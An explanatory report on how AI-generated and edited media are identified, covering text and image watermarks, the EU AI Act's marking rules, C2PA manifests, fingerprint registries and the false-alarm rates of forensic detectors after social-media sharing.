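That July the fact-checking site Lead Stories noticed that Gemini had contradicted itself about a video. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes how the site's staff then tested Gemini. They made an image and a video with it, and photographed and filmed a colleague. In each of four separate chats, they uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its counterpart and asked again. Gemini repeated its first answer all four times. In two chats it wrongly attributed a camera original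 to AI, and in the other two it missed a watermark.

These files had not gone through any damaging processing, and the watermark was probably intact. Schenk suspects that the chatbot mixed up the results after calling the detector. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this. Published false positive rates for decoders do not cover this kind of mistake.

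A "no watermark" result from Gemini needs care for other reasons too. Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, although other companies have adopted SynthID, and detecting a SynthID mark from ChatGPT requires OpenAI's separate checker. Some edits made with Google's own AI, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, are too small to label and detect, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* advises users to crop a screenshot tightly around the picture and not to upload collages. The surrounding screen presumably dilutes the mark, so Gemini could easily miss a watermark that is still there in an uncropped screenshot.

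### Text

A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model usually has several plausible candidates for the next word and picks among them at random. The watermark replaces the random numbers used for that choice with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words.

In a simplified version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, the software draws two candidates for each word from the model's list. The key and the preceding words determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1, and the software keeps a candidate with a 1 if either has it. When the two candidates are different words, the word it keeps has a 1 three times out of four. Anyone with the key can later recompute the value of every word and count the 1s. In text that a person wrote, about half the words should have a 1.

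A 200-word passage in which the candidates differed half the time would contain about 125 ones, while unmarked passages average 100 with a standard deviation of 7. A count that high, 3.5 standard deviations above the average, occurs by chance in about 2 of 10,000 unmarked passages. If the candidates differed for only a tenth of the words, as they might in a list of names and dates, the expected count would be 105, too close to 100 to tell the passage from an unmarked one. SynthID-Text gathers more evidence by running many such rounds for each word, but short and factual texts remain hard to identify.

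Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) describes a version of this method for Claude models. Anthropic expects the marks to be sparser in code and in factual passages, where only one word fits.

Copying and pasting text doesn't change its words, so the mark survives in full. Text has no real equivalent of JPEG compression, and editing comes closest. Suppose the key uses the four preceding words and an editor changes one word in ten at random. Only about 59% of the words are then unchanged and still follow the same four words. The 200-word passage drops from 125 ones to about 115, a level that roughly one unmarked passage in 50 also reaches. Excerpting also weakens the evidence, because fewer words remain to count. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists clipping and paraphrasing among the main unsolved problems.

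Translating Claude's text with another program replaces every word and removes the watermark. When Claude translates a person's text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark. For example, if a reporter writes an article in Polish and publishes Claude's English translation, the published article will be marked. The detector would correctly identify Claude's wording, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that an AI had written the story. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected.

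Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that some older models may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Neither document gives a false positive rate. Only regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, similar groups and selected businesses have access to the detector, so outsiders can't easily measure the rate.

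### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marking methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Robustness covers whether marks survive processing, while reliability bears most directly on false positives. Providers may consider cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The duty took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later date of 2 December for older systems.

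The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives the detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to prove to national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission.

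The code is based on the premise that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for content that circulates online. Signatories must therefore attach signed metadata to images, audio and video and also hide a watermark in them. The combination makes sense for files that platforms recompress. Signed metadata almost never identifies the wrong source by accident but seldom survives an upload, while a watermark is more likely to survive but also more likely to identify the wrong source. The code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve the metadata but does not require it.

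Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. It requires one for free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), although watermarks may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. Signatories may limit access to a text detector to verified experts because it could give misleading results, a sensible precaution against false accusations. They may restrict forensic detectors in the same way, since the drafters didn't consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

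Signatories must also tell users, where feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed copy of the result with a hash of the file. This could settle some disputes between people who have checked different copies of a picture.

Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can use their own documented tests to show how well their marks work, and the authorities may review those tests. The results of Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that reviewers could check whether a company measured its false positives with the same decision rule that its public detector uses.

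Each company still checks mainly for its own marks. Meta and TikTok recently added their own detectors, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). The picture-industry association CEPIC reports that signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is a shared standard for passing a file to the right detectors. If that meant running 50 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, about 5% of unmarked files would trigger at least one. The other option is a public signpost in the content that names the detector to use, which avoids the extra tests as long as the signpost survives processing.

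## Fingerprint lookup and the combination of signals

Software computes a fingerprint from whatever copy of a file it receives, so the fingerprint can't be lost in transit. Facebook may delete a photograph's metadata, and the camera may never have embedded a watermark, but software can still compute a fingerprint from the 720 by 540 copy. That fingerprint helps only if somebody stored the original's beforehand, and even then a search can return the wrong original.

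### From a picture to 256 bits

Meta's PDQ is a widely used fingerprint for images. Kazempourradi and colleagues and *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an outside test of Meta's software, describe how it works:

1. The software keeps only the picture's brightness and shrinks it to 64 by 64 values.
2. It applies the same cosine transform as JPEG, but to the whole small picture instead of separate blocks, and keeps 256 coefficients for the coarsest ripples.
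3. It finds the median of these coefficients and writes a 1 for each one above the median and a 0 for each of the others.
4. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their 256 bits differ.

Unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits, as two series of coin tosses would. PDQ's designers treat a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match.

Recompression changes few of these bits. Shrinking Facebook's copy to 64 by 64 averages about 95 pixels into each value, which would reduce the platform's typical error of 4.2 brightness levels to about 0.4 if the errors were independent from pixel to pixel. Only coefficients that were almost equal to the median are likely to cross it.

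*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) measured how resizing changes a picture's 256-bit PDQ code. On average, a resized picture's code differed from the original's in about 6 bits, while the codes of unrelated pictures differed in 128, with a standard deviation of about 8. Only 1.6% of the resized pictures kept exactly the same code, so a registry has to search for close codes as well as identical ones. In the worst case, resizing changed 118 bits, which no sensible threshold would accept.

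### Finding a lost manifest

To make a stripped manifest recoverable, C2PA has the signer record a soft binding in the manifest and keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Someone with a stripped file computes its fingerprint or reads its watermark, and the repository returns the matching manifest. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* does this for pictures carrying a TrustMark watermark. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved methods had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints. The ISCC, an international standard code, is the only fingerprint on the list that is an open standard for several kinds of media.

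A fingerprint search can cause a false binding, in which a file is matched to another file's record. If that record describes an AI image, the fact-checker gets a false AI attribution for a camera photograph. If it describes another photograph, the photographer, date and place may all be wrong, even though the record's signature is valid.

### How registry size multiplies errors

If an unregistered picture has probability p of falsely matching each registry entry, a search through N entries produces Np false matches on average. The chance of at least one false match is no higher than Np, even if the comparisons aren't independent.

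At one false match in 10 million comparisons, a registry of 100,000 pictures produces about one false match per hundred searches. A registry of ten million produces one per search. To get back to one per hundred searches, the rate must fall to one in a billion comparisons. For a registry of the more than 100 billion images and videos that people have made with Google's tools, it would have to fall to one in 10 trillion.

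Chance alone would rarely produce a false match with PDQ. If the bits of unrelated pictures were coin tosses, two codes would come within 30 bits of each other less than once in 10^30 comparisons. Chance matches are more likely with shorter codes. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no threshold that kept false matches to one in 100 million for two 64-bit fingerprints, ISCC and PDQ's forerunner pHash, because different pictures had identical codes more often than that.

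One solution is to avoid the search. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design by Collomosse and Parsons in which a watermark holds a short identifier that leads to the manifest, and a fingerprint stored in the manifest confirms that the manifest belongs to the picture. The software then compares the picture with one candidate (N = 1) instead of millions.

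Storing the fingerprint in a public manifest gives away part of the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues reconstructed recognisable thumbnails from stored fingerprints. Scrambling one of the fingerprints with a secret key prevented anyone without the key from doing this, but the shorter scrambled code detected 51.9% of copies instead of 61.2%. *Soft Redaction* proposes a cryptographic proof that two fingerprints are close, without disclosing the stored one.

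### What survived in the benchmark

For their fingerprint tests, Kazempourradi and colleagues built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. They treated 5,000 as registered originals and used the rest as distractors. They searched the registry with copies of 2,000 originals after 35 transformations, and with similar copies of photographs they had never registered. They used half of the unregistered photographs to set each method's threshold at one false match in 10 million comparisons. A copy counted as detected only if its true original was the best match and passed the threshold.

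PDQ detected 49.5% of the copies. DINOv2-B, a neural network that describes a picture with 768 numbers, detected 65.0%, the best result among methods licensed for commercial use.

These percentages depend heavily on the mix of transformations. Every method handled compression and rescaling almost perfectly, but these made up only about a fifth of the 35 transformations. The others included crops, rotations, captions and pictures pasted onto other pictures. PDQ would very probably recognise the photograph that went through Facebook and Telegram, if somebody had registered it.

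Cropping is much harder. When the researchers kept the central 70% of each side, PDQ ranked the true original first for none of the pictures, the ISCC for 12%, and DINOv2-S, a smaller version of the network, for 91%. PDQ's coefficients describe coarse patterns across the whole frame, so removing the edges changes nearly all of them, while DINOv2 responds more to what the picture shows. Pasting the picture into a screenshot template made every hash fail, and DINOv2 nearly always failed too.

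Audio fingerprints have a different weakness, pitch changes. Chromaprint, an open-source method, found the right track from every five-second excerpt but from only 1% of copies whose pitch had been raised by two semitones.

### Near-copies cause most false matches

On the other half of the unregistered photographs, PDQ falsely bound 267 of 26,820 queries (1.0%), as the Np formula predicts. DINOv2-S falsely bound 180. The false matches were largely near-copies rather than random coincidences. Sellers reuse the same artwork on cases for different phones and photograph the same ring with a different stone.

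Kazempourradi and colleagues had already removed the most obvious duplicates, which were 6,015 distractors and 486 of the 2,000 unregistered photographs. The table shows the results when they left these duplicates in and counted them as different pictures. SSCD and the winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest are networks trained specifically to find copies, but their training data is restricted to non-commercial use.

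| Fingerprint | Storage per picture | Copies detected, duplicates removed | Copies detected, duplicates left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 32 bytes | 49.5% | 21.4% |
| DINOv2-S | 1.5 KB | 61.2% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 3 KB | 65.0% | 19.9% |
| SSCD | 2 KB | 71.2% | 21.7% |
| 2021 contest winner | 1 KB | 75.5% | 21.2% |

A threshold strict enough to exclude the near-copies also excludes most of the genuine copies. How a registry groups its variants therefore matters more than which fingerprint it uses. News pictures probably raise the same problem, because several photographers at a press conference stand side by side and take bursts of almost identical frames.

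Checking each match against the stored original helped less than the researchers expected, because near-copies share most of their content and their distinctive points line up too. Requiring at least 12 such points to line up between the two pictures cut PDQ's false bindings from 267 to 134 and lowered detection by 1.4 percentage points. Eliminating every false match for DINOv2-S required 278 points, which left only 20.6% of the copies detected.

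The benchmark can't show whether any method reaches one false match in a billion comparisons. Its threshold-setting queries amount to about 2.7 billion comparisons, which would produce fewer than three false matches at that rate, and the benchmark reports a rate only when there are at least five. For video, thresholds meant to let through 1% of unregistered clips let through 3.2% to 6.8% of those in the second half, because they were set using only 20 source clips.

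### A match doesn't show that a file is unedited

A fingerprint that tolerates compression usually tolerates a small edit too. When Kazempourradi and colleagues altered 1% of a picture's area, SSCD still matched 99% of the pictures to their originals, so a picture with only a number plate changed would almost certainly still match its original. When they altered a quarter of the area, SSCD matched 33%.

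Once the search has found the original, however, software can compare the two pictures. The researchers aligned them, subtracted one from the other, and set the threshold so that the software would flag 1% of pixels in unedited pictures that had gone through the same processing. The F1 score for locating the edits was 0.75 when the researchers supplied the right original, 0.69 when DINOv2-S had to find it, and 0.53 when PDQ did. These scores are lower than those of learned semi-fragile watermarks, but here the share of untouched pixels that the software flags is known, at least for the kinds of processing tested.

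### Watermark and fingerprint together

Kazempourradi and colleagues also watermarked the registered files and put them through the same transformations. The table shows the share of transformed copies that each signal recovered.

| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | Watermark alone | Fingerprint alone | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | TrustMark-Q | DINOv2-S | 62% | 61% | 69% |
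| Audio | AudioSeal | Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | Video Seal | ISCC | 92% | 62% | 92% |

The video figures overstate how reliable the watermark would be in practice, because the verifier already knew which message to expect. A fact-checker with an unknown clip would have to compare its message with every registered message.

At least one of the two signals, the image watermark or the fingerprint, worked for 69% of the copies. If they failed independently, the figure would have been about 85%, so they often fail on the same copies. Only the watermark survived added noise and text overlays, only the fingerprint survived padding and a five-degree rotation, and neither survived large crops or screenshots. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the field, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that agreement between signals is informative only if one knows what the signals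 depend on in common. Two negative results on a heavily cropped picture are therefore little more informative than one.

These figures also do not measure how often a working service would give the right answer, because the service would also have to handle false messages. TrustMark's detector returned a valid message for 2.7% of searches with unmarked, unregistered pictures. Looking the message up in the registry removes nearly all of these errors. If the false messages are random, the chance that one matches any of ten million registered 61-bit messages is about 4 in a trillion. AudioSeal's 16-bit messages are too short to offer this protection.

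Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprint lookup. Adding the TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC code of 62% of the pictures enough that they no longer matched their unmarked originals. The same happened to 0.3% of pictures with PDQ and 5.7% with DINOv2-S. The researchers attribute the ISCC result to a step in which the software trims plain borders. A faint watermark in the white background of a product photograph changes how much the software trims, which shifts the rest of the picture. When the registry held the fingerprints of the unmarked pictures, the ISCC's detection rate for processed copies fell from 47% to 19%. A company that uses all three kinds of record should therefore add the watermark first, compute the fingerprint from the marked picture, and hash and sign the file last.

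### A valid manifest and a watermark that disagree

Suppose Facebook strips the manifest from the AI image but its watermark survives. A designer downloads the copy, adjusts the colours in Photoshop and exports it with Content Credentials. The new manifest accurately lists an edit made by a person. The signature is valid and the hash matches, but a watermark reader will identify the picture as AI-generated.

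Nemecek and colleagues call this an "Integrity Clash". C2PA's specification allows it, because the signing program doesn't have to look for a watermark and the signer doesn't have to declare that an AI system made the picture. The researchers signed the same 500 watermarked AI images with two manifests. One named the image generator, and the other described an edit and left out the field for the type of source. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool presented a test image as AI-generated with the first manifest and as human-edited with the second. The tool's only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' certificate.

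They then built a check that reads both signals and sorts files into four groups:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | No evidence either way | Evidence of AI origin only |
| Valid manifest | Manifest stands alone | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI, contradictory if not |

The check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including the 1,500 processed copies described earlier. The watermark kept at least 90% of its bits in every one of these, well above the 75% the check requires.

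The result shows that the contradiction is easy to detect when the watermark is strong. It is much weaker evidence about false accusations, because the researchers used a single watermark and tested only AI-generated pictures, with no signed camera photographs. They call the contradictory files "authenticated fakes", which was true of their own images but wouldn't always be elsewhere.

A genuine photograph can end up in the same group. In an example from Young and colleagues, someone trying to discredit a real photograph makes a trivial change to it with an AI "fill" or "erase" tool, which adds a watermark. Software that reads only the watermark then labels the whole picture as AI-generated or modified. They also note that photo apps may apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. They recommend showing which region changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that people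 can judge whether the edit matters.

A contradiction therefore shows only that one of the two records is incomplete or wrong. The signer may have concealed the picture's origin, the editing program may have had no record of it, an AI tool may have changed a small corner, or the watermark reader may have made a mistake. Jia and colleagues argue that software should show the conflict instead of merging the signals into one score.

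The opposite case is harder to notice. If the picture had carried a TrustMark watermark and the designer had cropped it to 70% of each side, the watermark would probably have been unreadable. The check would then have found a valid manifest and no contradiction, an outcome that Nemecek and colleagues regard as arguably more dangerous than the clash.

### What a joint check can conclude

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, assuming that a company keeps its own registry of all three. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those included a matching hash. These are some typical cases:

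| Manifest in the file | Watermark | Fingerprint | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, hash matches | Not needed | Not needed | Exact copy | High |
| Missing | Leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | Matches | Exact copy | High |
| Missing | Leads to a stored manifest whose hash differs | Matches | Media modified | Low |
| Missing | Not found | Matches, but the hash differs | Media modified | Lowest |
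| Missing | Not found | No match | Indeterminate | None |

The first row has the gap that Nemecek and colleagues describe, because software that stops at a valid manifest never reads the watermark. "High confidence" here means that the file is the one the signer signed, with the signer's statements intact, but not that those statements are true. Young and colleagues vouch for their truth only when a trusted company both generated and signed the file on its own servers.

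The second row applies only when a platform deletes the manifest and changes nothing else that the hash covers. Facebook and Telegram re-encode the picture, so the AI image in the running example falls into the third row even if its watermark and fingerprint both lead to the right manifest. The verdict "media modified" can lead to the same false tamper alarm as a hash mismatch.

For this reason, Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and that investigators get separate access to the rest. This would prevent many false tamper alarms, but someone using a public tool to check a picture saved from Facebook would usually learn nothing, even when the watermark had led to the right record. Young and colleagues acknowledge that each tool involves a trade-off between showing reliable results for less content and weaker results for more.

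An investigator can check the weaker results further by comparing the copy with a thumbnail of the original, if the stored manifest includes one. This would reveal a swapped face but might not reveal a changed digit. The camera photograph has no watermark, so the investigator has only the fingerprint to rely on. Young and colleagues give this kind of match their lowest level of confidence and say that a person should review it. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise treating it as a pointer to possible manifests, not as an identification.

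## Forensic detectors on recompressed and resized files

If nobody registered the camera photograph, the fact-checker has only the pixels of the copy that arrived over Telegram. Forensic detectors work from those pixels alone and are the only kind of check that runs on every file. Without an original for comparison, they have to infer which traces in the copy come from a platform and which from an editor or a generator.

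### Editing traces in an unedited photograph

One of the oldest methods looks for double JPEG compression. Anyone who edits a JPEG has to save it again, so a second save is a reason for suspicion. The second save is detectable because the two saves usually round to different steps. Suppose Facebook saves the photograph at its lowest observed quality, 61, where the divisor for the fine ripple in the earlier example is about 40. Every coefficient for that ripple becomes a multiple of 40. Telegram then divides by 15 and rounds, so 40 gives 3, 80 gives 5 and 120 gives 8. The file that arrives contains the values 0, 3, 5, 8, 11 and 13, but never 1, 2, 4, 6 or 7, which would all appear in a picture saved once.

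Gaps like these are good evidence that a file was saved twice, but they are not evidence that it was edited. If the second save is harsher, with a divisor of 15 followed by 40 for example, every value occurs again and the pattern is much fainter. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (Bergmann, Brand and Riess, 2025) traces this research back about 20 years. Later methods also detect two saves with identical divisors or with block grids that don't line up.

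Resampling leaves a second kind of trace. To paste a face into another picture, an editor usually has to enlarge, shrink or rotate it first. The software makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, and the weights repeat at regular intervals. If software doubles a picture's size by linear interpolation, every second pixel in a row is exactly the average of its two neighbours. A detector can search for this regularity, but Facebook's resizing creates it across the whole frame. When the AI image shrinks from 1,024 to 720 pixels, the weights repeat every 45 pixels. The trace is probably much fainter in the photograph, which shrinks far more.

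Error level analysis, which the forensic developer Neal Krawetz popularised, saves the picture once more at a chosen quality q and maps how far each pixel moves:

E(x, y) = |I(x, y) − I_q(x, y)|,

where I is the picture and I_q the resaved version. An area that has already been through the same compression hardly changes. With a divisor of 15, a coefficient of 30 comes back as 30, while a fresh value of 21 comes back as 15. A pasted area with a different history can therefore stand out. So can grass, hair and lettering in an untouched photograph, because fine detail tends to change more than a plain wall does. Mandala (2026), in *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis*, considers the method unreliable at a single quality level when nobody knows the picture's original quality.

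All three traces are more informative when they differ between parts of a picture, since resizing and recompression normally affect the whole picture in the same way. But such differences can also come from a platform's content-dependent filters or an app that adds a caption or a logo.

### How often edit detectors flag unedited pictures

Mandala's own detector applies error level analysis at seven quality levels and adds measurements of noise, edges and colour. It was tested on CASIA v2.0, a standard collection of 7,491 authentic and 5,123 edited pictures. The error rates in the last two columns below are calculated from Mandala's published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that both come from the same threshold.

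| Test pictures | AUC | Unedited pictures flagged | Edited pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG files only | 0.990 | about 3% | about 8% |
| All files, as distributed | 0.971 | about 14% | about 2% |
| All files, resaved at quality 95 | 0.952 | about 16% | about 5% |
| All files, resaved at quality 85 | 0.835 | about 32% | about 13% |

Saving the same pictures once at quality 85, Telegram's setting, more than doubles the false alarms, to about a third of unedited pictures. Mandala attributes this to recompression erasing the compression history that the method relies on. The detector reached an AUC of only 0.708 on a different collection of spliced pictures, and 0.499, no better than guessing, on pictures where someone had copied one area over another. A patch copied within one photograph has the same compression history as its surroundings.

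The first row excludes TIFF files because about 60% of CASIA's edited pictures are TIFFs and none of the authentic ones are. A rule that calls every TIFF edited therefore has an AUC of 0.80 without using any pixel data.

Researchers have also tested edit detectors on real uploads. According to *DF-Net* (2025), Wu and colleagues sent standard collections through Facebook, WhatsApp, Weibo and WeChat in 2022 and published the copies. *SDiFL* (2025) compared several methods and found that all of them located edits less well on social-network copies.

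Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, measured a similar loss from compression alone. Saving edited pictures once at quality 65 lowered the F1 score of three localisation tools by 0.08 each. TruFor fell from 0.66 to 0.58, MMFusion from 0.70 to 0.62 and ImageForensicsOSN from 0.56 to 0.48. ImageForensicsOSN lost as much as the other two even though it was trained specifically for social-network compression.

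Like the scores for learned watermarks, these figures don't give the share of unedited photographs that a tool would flag after an upload. The closest substitute is the 32% that Mandala's scores imply, which comes from one fairly simple detector tested on images compressed in a laboratory.

### Looking for a generator's traces

Image generators typically build a picture by enlarging a small internal version in several steps, which makes the values of neighbouring pixels correlated. A detector called NPR (Neighboring Pixel Relationships) looks for this correlation in the differences within 2-by-2 pixel blocks. Other detectors use CLIP, a general vision network that responds more to what a picture shows than to pixel-level patterns. Still others pass the picture through part of a generator and measure how much it changes.

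Processing can erase the traces these detectors look for, so that AI images pass as real. Li and colleagues warn that it can also leave block edges that resemble those traces, which can make real images look AI-generated. Dell'Anna and colleagues measured both effects in tests on Facebook, X and Telegram. They trained six detectors on unshared pictures only. The real pictures were 10,000 portraits from Flickr and 10,000 photographs of varied scenes. The table compares the original files with their Facebook copies.

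| Detector | Real portraits flagged | Other real photographs flagged | AI faces (StyleGAN2) detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50-ND | 0% → 4% | 0% → 11% | 100% → 85% |
| R50-E2P | 4% → 26% | 1% → 10% | 99% → 66% |
| MISLNet | 1% → 59% | 3% → 57% | 100% → 72% |
| CLIP-D | 5% → 21% | 2% → 1% | 94% → 80% |
| P2G | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 93% → 2% |
| NPR | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

NPR and P2G raised no false alarms on Facebook copies because they classified nearly every face as real. MISLNet flagged more than half of the genuine photographs. CLIP-D was the best detector overall, yet it flagged a fifth of the portraits but only 1% of the other photographs from the same platform. This may be because many of the AI pictures in its training data were faces, and StyleGAN2 had been trained on this portrait collection.

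Facebook caused the most false alarms. On Telegram and X, CLIP-D flagged 7% of the portraits and R50-ND flagged at most 3% of the photographs of either kind, but MISLNet still flagged between 21% and 45%. A false alarm rate for one of these detectors therefore applies only to the platform and kind of picture on which it was measured.

### RRDataset

A picture that spreads widely is uploaded more than once. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* introduced RRDataset, the largest of these tests to put every picture through several uploads. It has 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. In each group, 6,000 show subjects that fact-checkers worry about, such as war, disasters, politics and public health, and the rest show everyday life. The real pictures of the sensitive subjects come from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and the United Nations. The researchers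 shared the pictures on eight services, putting 10% through two rounds of sharing, 25% each through three, four and five, and 15% through six.

They then tested 17 detectors. They had first trained nearly all of these on images from one generator and tuned them on part of RRDataset. The table shows five with very different results. "Photographed again" covers four methods in equal shares: scanning a printout, photographing a printout, photographing a screen and photographing a projection.

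| Detector | Real images flagged: original | Shared | Photographed again | AI images detected: original | Shared | Photographed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 4.5% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| DNF | 0.95% | 5.55% | 0.02% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 0.05% |
| GramNet | 25.4% | 24.3% | 38.0% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Fusing | 7.5% | 1.0% | 26.0% | 87.2% | 7.4% | 30.8% |
| SAFE | 11.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

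Sharing mostly made the detectors miss more AI images. Detection fell for 14 of the 17, while false alarms fell for 12 and rose for 5. DNF had the largest rise in false alarms, nearly sixfold, although its detection rate did not change. Both rates barely changed for DRCT. DNF and DRCT rely on diffusion models, the type behind most current image generators. DNF uses one to extract features from the image it is judging, while DRCT's designers used one to redraw images for its training. The researchers think diffusion-based detectors are often robust to sharing.

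The drop in false alarms seldom means that a detector has become more reliable. Before sharing, SAFE had the highest detection rate of all 17 detectors. It flagged only 0.9% of the shared AI images and 1.2% of the shared real ones, so an alarm from it on a shared image is no evidence that the image is AI-generated.

Photographing the pictures again impaired the detectors much more, and 16 of the 17 detected fewer AI images. DNF detected 5 in 10,000. The camera resamples the whole image, adds its own noise and colours, and leaves little of the generator's fine detail. RRDataset labels each picture by its original source, which is what a fact-checker wants to know, even though the new file is a photograph. False alarms rose for 7 detectors, and Fusing went from flagging one real picture in 13 to one in 4. These tools are therefore unreliable on newspaper clippings and phone pictures of television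 screens, whether the original image was real or AI-generated.

The study also tested how ten general-purpose chatbots that accept images, all from 2025 or earlier, classified the pictures. GPT-4o flagged 7% of the real originals, 10% of the shared copies and 23% of the rephotographed ones. Nine of the ten chatbots flagged more real pictures after they were rephotographed.

People showed the same tendency in a test with 192 participants. Those who saw everyday scenes called 18% of the real originals and 28% of the shared copies AI-generated. Those who saw news subjects did so for 16% of the originals, 21% of the shared copies and 35% of the rephotographed pictures. In the everyday-scene group, 70% said they lean toward AI-generated when they can't decide, compared with 89% in the news group.

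### When the file format gives the answer

Research on AI images has a problem similar to CASIA's TIFF problem. If every real picture in a training set is a JPEG and every generated one is a PNG, which stores pixels without loss, a network can separate the two by detecting JPEG's traces, without learning anything about generators. It will score well on test pictures from the same collection. In use, it would tend to flag as AI-generated a genuine photograph that never went through JPEG, such as one developed from a camera's raw file, and to pass an AI image that someone had saved once as a JPEG.

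GenImage, a widely used image collection, has this flaw. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) examined how it affects detectors that are not trained on real and generated examples. One such detector encodes and decodes a picture with the autoencoder of the generator Stable Diffusion, then measures how far the result is from the input. The distance should be smaller for generated pictures. Zhou and Wang ran this detector on 800 real and 700 generated images from GenImage, using two networks to measure the distance.

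With one of the networks, AlexNet, the AUC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.757 after compression at quality 70 and 0.762 at quality 50. This was probably because the real pictures had already been through JPEG, so another save changed them less than it changed the generated ones. Zhou and Wang therefore saved every picture at quality 95 first and repeated the test. The AUC then rose half as much, from 0.749 to 0.760, and nearly all of that rise came from one older generator, BigGAN. With the other network, VGG-16, compression lowered the AUC in both versions of the test.

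Correcting for format changed the scores on uncompressed pictures by at most 0.01, so in this audit the confound distorted the claims about robustness more than the headline results. The choice between resizing pictures to 512 pixels and cropping them at their native size mattered far more. It moved the VGG-16 score from 0.911 to 0.528 for BigGAN images and from 0.834 to 0.989 for Midjourney images. Zhou and Wang measured only how well the scores rank pictures, so their results don't include a false alarm rate at any threshold.

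Removing the shortcut is simple. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector called CuRe, whose designers saved all the generated training images as JPEGs at quality 96 to match the real ones. This is worthwhile because, in their analysis, the internal features of a conventionally trained network separated images of two different JPEG qualities.

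### What balanced accuracy hides

CuRe scored 81.5% on RRDataset, and the best of its nine rivals scored 75.1%. These scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of AI images detected and the share of real images passed. A score of 81.5% could mean no false alarms and 37% of AI images missed, no AI images missed and 37% of real images flagged, or anything in between. Someone deciding whether to accuse a photographer therefore needs the two error rates separately.

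Cannas and colleagues tested nine detectors of AI images and reported both false alarms and missed detections. Two of the detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on original files, but they made different errors. One flagged almost no real pictures and missed 46% of the generated ones, while the other flagged 29% of the real pictures and missed 16% of the generated ones.

A detector with low accuracy can also have a low false alarm rate. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on receipts, tables, posters and screenshots made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. FreqNet classified only 58% of the images correctly because it missed five in six of the generated ones, but it flagged just 50 of the 5,986 real ones (0.8%). UnivFD had an accuracy of 50% and flagged 6.4% of the real images and 7.9% of the generated ones, so its alarms were almost no evidence that an image was generated.

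### Neural codecs and AI enhancement

Compression formats that use neural networks often make a real photograph look generated to detectors, which ordinary JPEG rarely does. JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025, uses one network to turn the picture into a compact code, rounds the code, and uses a second network to rebuild the picture. The second network enlarges a small internal version, much as an image generator does, and Cannas and colleagues found that it leaves peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum similar to those left by generators.

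The nine detectors' test pictures were compressed with both formats. The table gives the median across the detectors, with the range in brackets. File sizes are in bits per pixel (24 for an uncompressed colour picture).

| Processing | Real images flagged | AI images missed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 4% (0 to 30%) | 23% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 1% (0 to 25%) | 60% |
| JPEG AI, 1.0 bits per pixel | 8% (0 to 97%) | 26% |
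| JPEG AI, 0.5 bits per pixel | 38% (2 to 98%) | 22% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | 72% (16 to 99%) | 7% |

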